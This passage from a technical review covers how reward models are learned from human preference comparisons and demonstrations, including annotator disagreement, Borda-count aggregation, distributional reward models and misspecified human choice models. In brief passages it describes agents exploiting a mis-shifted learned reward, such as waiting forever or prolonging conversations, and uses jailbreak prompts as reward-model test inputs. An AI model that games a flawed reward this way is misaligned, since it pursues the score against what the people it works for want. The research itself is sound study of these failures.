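| Errors in the AI's answers | 14% | 24% |

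Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. But reading a pair of answers only suggests what people might disagree about. If one answer is long and the other short, a careless click on the short one looks like a preference for brevity. The three people who read the pairs also agreed only moderately with one another (κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

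Asking people the same question twice shows more directly how much each person's choices vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases where they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better". If nobody had switched to "about the same", these rates would fit people who pick their usual choice 85% and 71% of the time. Some people probably did switch, so they reversed their preferences less often than these figures suggest. Even so, much of the variation in this small group came from people changing their own answers.

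Annotators' reading patterns also suggest that some disagreement comes from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read as they compared two answers. Those who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, while rereading was more common among annotators who agreed. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found some evidence of stable habits too, as individual annotators favoured particular labels and styles of explanation, but they were judging how sentences relate in meaning, not which answer they preferred.

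The evidence suggests that disagreement between people comes from a mixture of stable tastes, ambiguous requests and inconsistency. Nobody can yet say how much each contributes in a typical preference dataset, because that would require many annotators to judge the same pairs more than once.

### How a single score counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options.

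Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

The trained model scores B about 0.3 higher than A, although 60% of annotators like A best. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers developers chose to include.

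A's supporters could return A to first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value if the answer discusses the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Discussing the grant then gains an average of 1.2 units per user. But if everyone chooses the answer they value more, 80% choose the one without the grant, and the trained model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

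If the low-income students gained only 2 from the information, the average would be −0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average value if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every option, as in Thurstone's Case V. Pooling does the most harm when people disagree mainly about particular answers. Average value isn't an ideal standard either, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

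### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. In the simpler of two versions, the reward model outputs an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and the preference model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated noise (Φ is again the normal curve), but the spread now reflects differences between annotators or instructions as well as mistakes.

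One pair is not enough to determine the spread. A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10 both predict a 60–40 split. The algorithm has to use results from many pairs. For example, if an answer wins about 60% of the time against good and bad answers alike, its spread must be large.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained a reward model on both halves together, without labels showing which half each comparison came from. In the resulting model, the answers accounted for 53% of the variation in value and hidden context accounted for the rest. The answers accounted for 89% when they trained the model on only the helpfulness half, and 77% when they trained it on only the harmlessness half.

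They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The distributional results below come from the second version, which assigns a probability to each of several possible values.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
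|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by near-worst value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The near-worst value is the 1st percentile of an answer's distribution, which is low if the answer scores badly on either standard. The improvement depended on ranking by this value, because ranking by the average did worse than using a single score. The hidden context was also a difference in instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can detect disagreement between people.

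Zhang and colleagues used the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets to test whether reward models can identify pairs of responses that divide annotators. They measured how often a model gave a more divisive pair a higher disagreement score than a less divisive one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. When a model gives each response a single score, the only sign of disagreement is a small gap between the two scores, and these models were right 40% to 49% of the time. This is partly because majority-vote labels record a three-to-one split as if everyone agreed, but training on every annotator's answer didn't help.

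The original distributional method reached 55% and 57% on the two datasets, but it predicted individual choices poorly. Zhang and colleagues improved it by using ties and the stated strength of preferences, and by letting the values of similar answers rise and fall together. Their version reached 62% and 58% and predicted choices as well as a single score did, but a developer using it to find divisive pairs would still miss many of them.

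Replacing annotators with an AI judge also hides disagreement. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner for 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Groups that comparisons can't reveal

A large spread shows that opinions vary, but not who holds which opinion or how those opinions relate to each other. For example, two populations could each be split equally between two rankings.

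| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank | Everyone's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| Second | A, C, B | B, C, A | C |

In both populations, people split 50–50 on every pair. A developer looking for a compromise should choose B for the first population and C for the second, but can't tell the two apart, even with unlimited comparisons, if each person judges only one pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a similar general result, that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotators and rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In this example, having each annotator judge all three pairs would also be enough, as long as the dataset records who made each judgment.

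Stronger assumptions can make the problem easier. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies populations with exactly two types of people, each of whom follows the Bradley–Terry model. With three options, there are five unknowns (two free scores for each type and the size of one type) but only three proportions to estimate them from. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten proportions, which may be enough to determine them. Fang and colleagues distinguish a strict standard for success, which requires the scores to be recoverable whatever they are, from a weaker one that allows exceptions making up a vanishingly small share of the possibilities.

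Even the weaker standard depends on the assumed number of types and on each type's errors being logistic. Recording which annotator made each choice is a safer way to find groups than inferring them from the choice model.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Developers can also try to reduce the mismatch between people and preference models by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a study first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' 2022 study and randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards partial return or regret.

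The table gives the share of answers that matched the clip each model ranks higher, which doesn't depend on the logistic curve.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Match in control group | Match in steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's value | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed each clip's value | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
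| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
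| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, the screen showed one group each clip's partial return as a "score" and another group its regret as an "opportunity cost". Nobody told subjects to use these numbers, but each group's preferences moved clearly towards its target model (p < 0.01). Developers couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

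The size of this effect is uncertain because the groups judged different mixtures of pairs. Pairs in which one clip ended the game early made up 46% of the partial return group's comparisons and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. Ending the game brings a large reward or penalty, so these pairs may have been easier to predict.

The training experiment avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs. Subjects learned to calculate partial return or regret, then practised choosing by that measure, with feedback. Both trained groups again moved towards their target (p < 0.01). But the researchers also changed the question, asking the control group which path they preferred and the partial return group which path had "the highest score so far". Some of the effect may therefore come from the question rather than the training.

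When subjects moved from the delivery game to a new spaceship game, only the partial return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate. Subjects trained on regret felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned than those trained on partial return did. They also found it harder to stay focused, rating the difficulty at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. The control group's answers already matched regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

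Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05), but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well regret predicted the answers (p = 0.69).

The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was wise only when the van was far from its destination, but even then it could turn out badly. The researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with" to steer them towards change in expected return, which measures how things turned out. Neither this question nor the one about decision-making significantly shifted answers towards its target model. The question about starting instead significantly improved the fit of the regret model, with p < 0.05 in the main text and p < 0.01 in an appendix. The control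 group's answers matched the two models about equally well, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people naturally judge decisions or results.

Except in the first experiment, the p-values are probably too small, because the tests treated hundreds of answers as independent observations although they came from nine or ten people per group.

The researchers screened subjects much as Knox and colleagues had. In the training experiment they removed 19 of 49 subjects: 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the experiment on wording they removed 33 of 60. They lost the record of exclusions from the first experiment. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but removing nearly half of some groups and almost nobody from another can undo that.

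### Rewards learned from steered answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned reward functions from people's answers and checked how often these led to near-optimal driving. Showing people either partial return or regret helped at almost every dataset size. Training people on regret helped in both games, and training them on partial return helped in the new game.

In the original game, however, reward functions learned from the partial return group's answers did worse than those learned from the control group's. The paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards does not account for this result. The constant-shift problem probably caused it, because most of the randomly generated clips did not end early. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early, partial return led to near-optimal driving more often for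 every group. Answers that fit the assumed model are therefore of limited use if the comparisons do not determine the reward function.

Both reworded questions improved the learned rewards in the game without chance, even though the one about decision-making barely changed how well regret predicted people's answers. When the game involved chance, the question about starting helped, while the one about decision-making gave mixed results. The researchers compared success rates by eye, without statistical tests, so small differences between groups of nine or ten people may be accidental.

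### Annotation as a survey

People may also answer differently because they know how their answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that people often adjust their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach the system norms they want it to have. They cite two papers by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024) and *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025).

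A result could reverse if some annotators choose the response they like and others choose the one they think an AI should give. If 60% of annotators prefer A for themselves, but a quarter of those choose B because they think an AI should behave that way, A's share falls to 45%. Whether this is a distortion depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone building a personal assistant may want to know what users like, while someone setting rules for a public chatbot may care more about how people think it should behave. In a dataset that mixes the two kinds of answer, the question each annotator was answering is another hidden context.

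*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) treats preference collection as survey design. On this view, an annotator's choice is a response to a particular question on a particular screen, and developers can't assume that it reveals a fixed preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues' finding that annotators have considerable freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and that their judgements often vary.

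*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes a similar case formally. An annotator may prefer either answer or have no preference, and the response depends both on that and on how the researcher asks. A single response under one set of conditions can't separate a real preference from an effect of the method. Researchers could repeat some comparisons with a different wording or rating scale and check which preferences stay the same. This costs more per pair, but it tests whether the method affects the responses, which a larger dataset collected in one way can't do.

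### Whether steering changes what the answers measure

If answers depend on the question, steering people towards a preference model might change what the data measure. Someone who learns to add up scores may base their answers on the total instead of on what they want. Subjects trained on partial return were probably following a rule that they didn't always endorse, since they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained on regret rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3.

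Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't change a person's reward function, only how the person expresses it. They also argue that the training didn't simply teach people the game's rewards more thoroughly. If it had, a trained group's answers should have fitted both the partial return model and the regret model better than the control group's did. But the answers of the group trained on partial return fitted the regret model worse.

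The reply is convincing for the delivery game. The researchers set the rewards themselves, and an answer can give information about rewards without expressing a preference. If people correctly report which clip has the higher total reward by their own standards, an algorithm that assumes partial return can learn those standards, even if they prefer the agent's behavior in the other clip.

The claim that a question's wording changes only how people express their preferences is less convincing where annotators bring their own values. A person comparing two pieces of health advice might choose the kinder one when asked about immediate outcomes and the stricter one when asked about good decisions. They could be judging the advice by the same goals over different periods, or the question could have changed which goals they considered. To find out, researchers could put each question to a separate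 group, learn a reward function from each group's answers using the preference model that matches the question, and compare the resulting systems. If the systems behaved alike and both groups approved of them, that would support the claim.

Developers could also ask both questions deliberately, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest. With a lottery, answers about outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, and answers about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both if each answer were labeled with its question.

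## What a wrong choice model does to the learned reward

A preference model can be wrong about people and still produce a good system. In the earlier example of annotators who answer 10% of questions at random, a model that doesn't account for the random answers estimates true gaps of 5 and 8 as 2.82 and 2.94. The order is still right, so a system that can choose any outcome will choose the best one.

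But suppose the system has to choose between an outcome that is certain to be 5 below the best and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of one that is 8 below it. The gamble is 5.6 below the best on average, so the system should choose the certain outcome. With the fitted gaps, the gamble appears to be 2.06 below the best on average and the certain outcome 2.82 below, so the system chooses the gamble.

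Most research on this kind of misspecification, where the assumed choice model doesn't match real choices, uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs a task and an algorithm infers the reward function from their actions. The usual choice model is again noisy rationality. In state s, the person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* has the same meaning as in the regret model. Demonstrators have to plan and carry out behavior that annotators only have to judge, so errors found with demonstrations may be larger or smaller with comparisons.

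### A short-sighted demonstrator

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with several kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They then inferred each demonstrator's rewards, assuming either the correct model of the irrationality or noisy rationality. They scored each inference by the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

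One test world was a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. Falling into a hole subtracted 10, and one move in five slipped sideways. A short-sighted demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, so it may walk to a small reward nearby when a larger one is too far away for it to consider. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

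A simplified calculation shows how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose the nearby reward is worth 1 and the distant one 4, and the algorithm starts by giving equal odds to these values and to the same values swapped. If it assumes β = 1 and ignores distance and danger, each walk to the nearby reward multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped values by e³, or about 20. After five walks, those odds are 3.3 million to one. The algorithm's score is then 15, where lower is better, compared with 0.69 if it had ignored the demonstrations. An algorithm that modelled the demonstrator as unable to see the distant reward would have left the odds even.

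Chan and colleagues also found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality could be worse than learning nothing from the demonstrations. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself, since algorithms that modeled the irrationality correctly often learned more from irrational demonstrators than from perfectly rational ones.

The grid also shows how irrational behaviour can be more informative about the reward than rational behaviour. If the distant reward is worth 4, a perfect planner detours around the hole to reach it whether the nearby reward is worth 1 or nothing, so its behaviour doesn't distinguish the two cases. A short-sighted demonstrator goes to the nearby reward only if it is worth something. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, demonstrations from a driver who planned three steps ahead removed half of the algorithm's uncertainty. Those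 from a driver who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none, because that driver behaved in much the same way under all four reward functions.

In tests on 20 randomly generated worlds, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative about the reward than perfect rationality. An algorithm needs a precise model of the irrationality to gain this advantage, but a rough model is often enough to avoid the worst errors. Assuming the right kind of irrationality at the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noisy rationality. So was assuming that a demonstrator discounted the future too heavily when it actually planned only a few steps ahead.

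These results all come from simulated demonstrators with one irrationality each, and the researchers knew the true rewards. Real people have several irrationalities at once, and nobody has a complete list.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a discouraging answer and a more hopeful one, again for demonstrations. It measures a model's error by the model's divergence from real behaviour, which is its extra cross-entropy loss compared with a perfectly correct model.

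In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a lever to any position from 0 to 1, a small error in the choice model can cause a large error in the learned reward. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

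The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Suppose people whose true rewards favour lever positions near 0 also have an odd liking for positions in a band around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. Even if this liking makes them a billion times as likely to choose a position in the band, only about one choice in a thousand falls there, and the divergence is about 0.02. But an observed choice inside the band is strong evidence that the person's rewards favour positions near 0, while under the assumed model it is evidence that they favour positions near 1.

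Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist. Their more hopeful theorem limits the error under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The condition is that the log probability of each choice, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. If this holds for both the person and the model, improving the model steadily lowers the upper limit on the error.

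The condition is hard to meet for comparisons. If the only unknown is the gap between two options and p is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the better one, the curvature is p(1 − p). The curvature falls from 0.25 for equal options to 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so including gaps that large makes the guarantee about 38 times weaker. Annotators with a constant error rate don't meet the condition at all, because their probability of a wrong answer stops falling as the gap grows. In the example at the start of this section, the divergence at a gap of 5 is only 0.07, but the fitted gap is too small by 2.2.

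Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people who steered a spacecraft onto a landing pad in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's location using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation policy itself. The closer the model was to the players' real behaviour, the smaller the error. This is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the imitation policy. Someone who instead adds a plausible bias to a model might move it further from real behaviour.

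They found a similar relationship for simulated players who had not finished learning the game. Annotators can also improve as they work. Suppose β is 0.5 for the first half of an annotator's answers and 2 for the second half. A single fit to all the answers estimates a gap of 1 as 1.1 and a gap of 5 as 3.2. The order is right, but the larger gap comes out as about three times the smaller one instead of five times. Letting β change over the session would fix this.

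Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure reward errors. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a large error by that measure but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs produces a small error but the opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

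The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate study what can be guaranteed for a wide range of possible reward functions, while the experiments by Hong and colleagues cover a few natural biases and very simple rewards. A wrong choice model is less of a risk for a developer who already knows a lot about the reward function.

Another weakness of demonstrations is that the algorithm has to assume what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) found that wrong assumptions about the available options can be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because both options are on the screen.

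### When the right order is enough

A system that only needs to find the best behaviour can tolerate a much worse choice model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for learning from demonstrations. Suppose an algorithm assumes noisy rationality and has unlimited data from a person who takes every action at least occasionally. The learned reward function is certain to have the same best behaviour as the true one if the person takes the best actions most often in every state, regardless of exactly how often they make each mistake.

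For example, a person at a junction might go left 60% of the time, straight on 30% and right 10%. At β = 1, the algorithm infers that straight on is 0.69 worse than left and right is 1.79 worse. If the true differences are 1 and 1.2, both inferred differences are wrong, but the algorithm still correctly ranks left as best.

The ranking of other behaviours can still be wrong. If the robot can't always go left, it may have to choose between going straight on and tossing a coin between left and right. The coin toss is 0.6 worse than left on average, so it is better than going straight on. Under the inferred rewards, it is 0.90 worse, so the robot goes straight on. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy rationality guarantees the correct ranking of all policies only if the assumed model is right about everything except possibly β. A model that assumes perfect rationality isn't guaranteed to find even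 the best behaviour if it is wrong in any way.

Noisy rationality also loses its guarantee if the algorithm is wrong about how the environment works or how heavily the person discounts the future. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, so they value a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 two steps later equally. An algorithm that assumes a 10% discount per step infers that the later reward is worth 1.23. A robot that plans with the 10% discount should wait, because 4 in two steps is worth 3.24 now, but with the inferred reward it values both options equally. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected small errors in the discount rate to do less harm, but their 2024 analysis, which includes wrong discount rates, suggests that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

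A similar argument works for comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by the average share of people who prefer them to the others. Suppose each option has one score, and people choose it more often the higher its score and the lower its rival's. A higher-scoring option then does at least as well as a lower-scoring one against every rival, so it has a higher average. The fitted order is right even if the choice curve isn't logistic, and a constant error rate doesn't change it. This helps explain why reward models for language can work well with a poor model of mistakes. The right order may not be enough when an agent adds up rewards over many steps, because errors in the gaps between rewards can change which total is higher.

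The argument fails when some options are easier to compare than others, even if people choose the better option most often in every pair. Suppose people slightly prefer Rome to Paris, with or without a small bonus:

| Comparison | People's choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rome over Paris with bonus | 51% | 34% |
| Rome over Paris | 52% | 69% |
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 99% | 82% |

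Rome wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted model ranks Paris with the bonus first because that option beats plain Paris so often. With comparisons, the best option can therefore be the most popular choice in every pair and still not rank first.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

The standard model can also succeed because it learns advantages rather than rewards. If people judge clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up rewards, it learns each step's advantage, which is how much the action falls short of the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when an agent then treats the advantage as a reward.

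If the learned advantage has no errors, the agent still learns the best behaviour. Advantages are never positive, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent can reach it only by taking the best action every time. Learning is also easier than with the true rewards, because the advantage immediately indicates whether an action was a mistake, before its consequences appear.

The problem is the constant that comparisons of equally long clips can't determine. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and the algorithm learns advantages that are all too high by 1.5:

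| Action | True advantage | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wait | −1 | 0.5 |
| Step away from the goal | −2 | −0.5 |

An agent that treats the learned values as rewards never reaches the goal. From five steps away, it would collect 7.5 in total by walking straight there, but it can collect 0.5 per step forever by waiting. An agent that instead takes the action with the highest learned value in each state still walks to the goal.

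More generally, an agent avoids finishing if it can loop back to the same state with a positive total reward, and tries to finish if every loop has a negative total. This is harmful when the true best behaviour is the opposite. In the paper's 1,080 training runs on small grids, this rule accurately predicted when treating the advantage as a reward would help or hurt.

The main fix, which Knox and colleagues used in the delivery game, is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is zero. This moves the highest value in each state closer to zero. It greatly improved the behaviour of agents that treated the advantage as a reward, but the values didn't reach zero, so an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end often remained. Agents that took the highest-valued action barely needed the fix. The preferences were simulated using the regret model, so the experiments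 show what happens if people compare regret, but they don't test whether people do.

Developers of language models often train them to maximise the score of each response separately, even in conversations with many turns. If the score is a reward, this ignores everything later in the conversation. Suppose answering an ambiguous request immediately earns a reward of 3 and ends the conversation, while asking a clarifying question earns 0 but leads to an answer that earns 5. A language model trained on immediate rewards will answer straight away. If annotators judge by regret, the score is an advantage, which is 0 for the clarifying question and −2 for the immediate answer, so a model that maximises it will correctly ask the question.

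Training is the same in both cases, so its success doesn't show what the score measures. The regret interpretation also requires annotators to foresee how the conversation will continue. If developers added up the scores over a whole conversation, the arbitrary constant would matter again, because a positive one would reward a language model for keeping the conversation going.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

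A simple remedy is to keep noisy rationality but measure how noisy people are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, where a person decides when to halt a robot. They gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it and chose the rationality level β that made this feedback most likely. The algorithm then used this β to infer an unknown reward function.

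Fitting β would change nothing for a single kind of feedback with a free reward scale, because only the product of β and the reward gap affects the choices. Fitting β matters here because the algorithm starts with a fixed set of possible rewards. It also matters when an algorithm combines several kinds of feedback, since their relative β values set the weight each one gets.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is equally likely to be 1 better or 1 worse than B, and the algorithm sees one choice between them. The last column gives the average negative log probability that the algorithm then assigns to the truth. It would be 0.69 if the algorithm ignored the choice.

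| True β | Assumed β | Chance that the person is right | Algorithm's confidence in the person | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 1.89 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 62% | 0.48 |

An algorithm that overestimates how reliably a person chooses will treat their mistakes as strong evidence of what they want. Underestimating reliability makes learning too slow, but more answers can make up for that. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as β, the assumed reliability, rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β. The researchers therefore recommend guessing a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

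A fitted β can also compensate for some systematic biases. In simulated demonstrations, it improved the results for short-sighted people and for people who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimistic people, whose best β varied with the reward function, so a value measured on one task didn't suit the next. The best β for short-sighted people stayed about the same across reward functions, but even for them, an algorithm with an exact model of the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

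Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people in a grid game. Slippery controls made demonstrations difficult, and fitting β improved the rewards learned from them. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could request comparisons when the fitted β indicated that demonstrations were poor. The study was small, and unlike most annotators, the participants worked from a reward function that the researchers had given them.

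### Mistakes that people repeat

Even with a fitted β, noisy rationality treats mistakes as independent of each other, but people often repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A for four days in a row. If the rewards are known, noisy rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day, because the earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

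Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply noisy rationality to whole policies. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to

exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy can be expected to produce. A person probably has a good policy but may have a slightly worse one, and tends to stick to it. Each observed action then changes the odds of the possible policies.

Suppose only routes A and B exist, B's reward is higher by 1, β is 1 and people follow their usual route 90% of the time. Before the first day, the chance that a person's usual route is A is 27%. After the person takes A four days in a row, that chance is over 99.9%, and the predicted chance of A on the fifth day is 90%. If each day's choice were independent, the predicted chance would still be 27%.

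Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, which represent a person's habits. They trained it to produce policies that earned high rewards but differed from one another. They then simulated a game for each of 50,000 sampled policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

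The test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchens, ordinary noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although it started each game of about three minutes with no human data.

Part of this success came from predicting that players would stand still, which they did most of the time. A version that had no information about the rewards also scored well this way. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the moments when players stood still, that version did poorly and noisy rationality improved, but their model still predicted better than noisy rationality. It was slightly less accurate than the imitation model.

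The experiment studied actions in a game, not comparisons, and the researchers already knew the reward function. They expect better predictions to improve reward learning but didn't test this. An equivalent model for comparisons would treat an annotator's choices as linked, so that someone who has repeatedly chosen the longer answer becomes more likely to do so again. But without knowing the annotator's goals, an algorithm can't distinguish a bad habit from a preference for detail.

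### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem has no purely statistical solution. As Skalse and Abate summarised the result in 2024, no algorithm can learn both a reward function and a model of the person's behaviour from a single dataset, even if it favours the simplest joint explanation.

The person in the earlier example, who acts against their own preferences, fits the Bradley–Terry formula with a negative β. Reversing the signs of β and of every gap leaves all predictions unchanged, so no number of comparisons can rule out such a person.

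Favouring simplicity doesn't help much, since this explanation is only a minus sign or two longer than the ordinary one. Another possibility is that the person has no goals and their choices follow a fixed pattern. Any combination of goals and mistakes that reproduces the choices also describes that pattern, so it can't be much simpler than the pattern's shortest description. The true explanation may even be more complicated, because it has to describe the person's biases as well as their goals.

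This rules out learning goals from choices alone, but a weak additional assumption might be enough, such as that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. That assumption excludes the person who acts against their own goals, and for demonstrations it is close to the condition under which Skalse and Abate guarantee the best behaviour. But it is false for consistent biases, where a developer most needs to correct people's choices. The short-sighted demonstrator usually walks to the smaller reward, and in the reading task by Wen and colleagues, time-limited readers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training.

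Another option is to learn the bias from several tasks at once, assuming that people's goals change from task to task but their biases don't. Shah and colleagues tried this with demonstrations in 2019 and concluded, according to Hong and colleagues, that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues report that it improved very little on assuming noisy rationality, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning. Better networks might therefore help, but even data from several tasks can't rule out that a person wants the opposite of what they appear to want in every task and always acts against their own goals.

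Researchers can rule out that person by giving people a known goal and seeing whether they pursue it. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β this way. The method also assumes that people make the same kind of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Their results suggest that whether this holds depends on the bias, since the same β worked across reward functions for short-sightedness but not for optimism.

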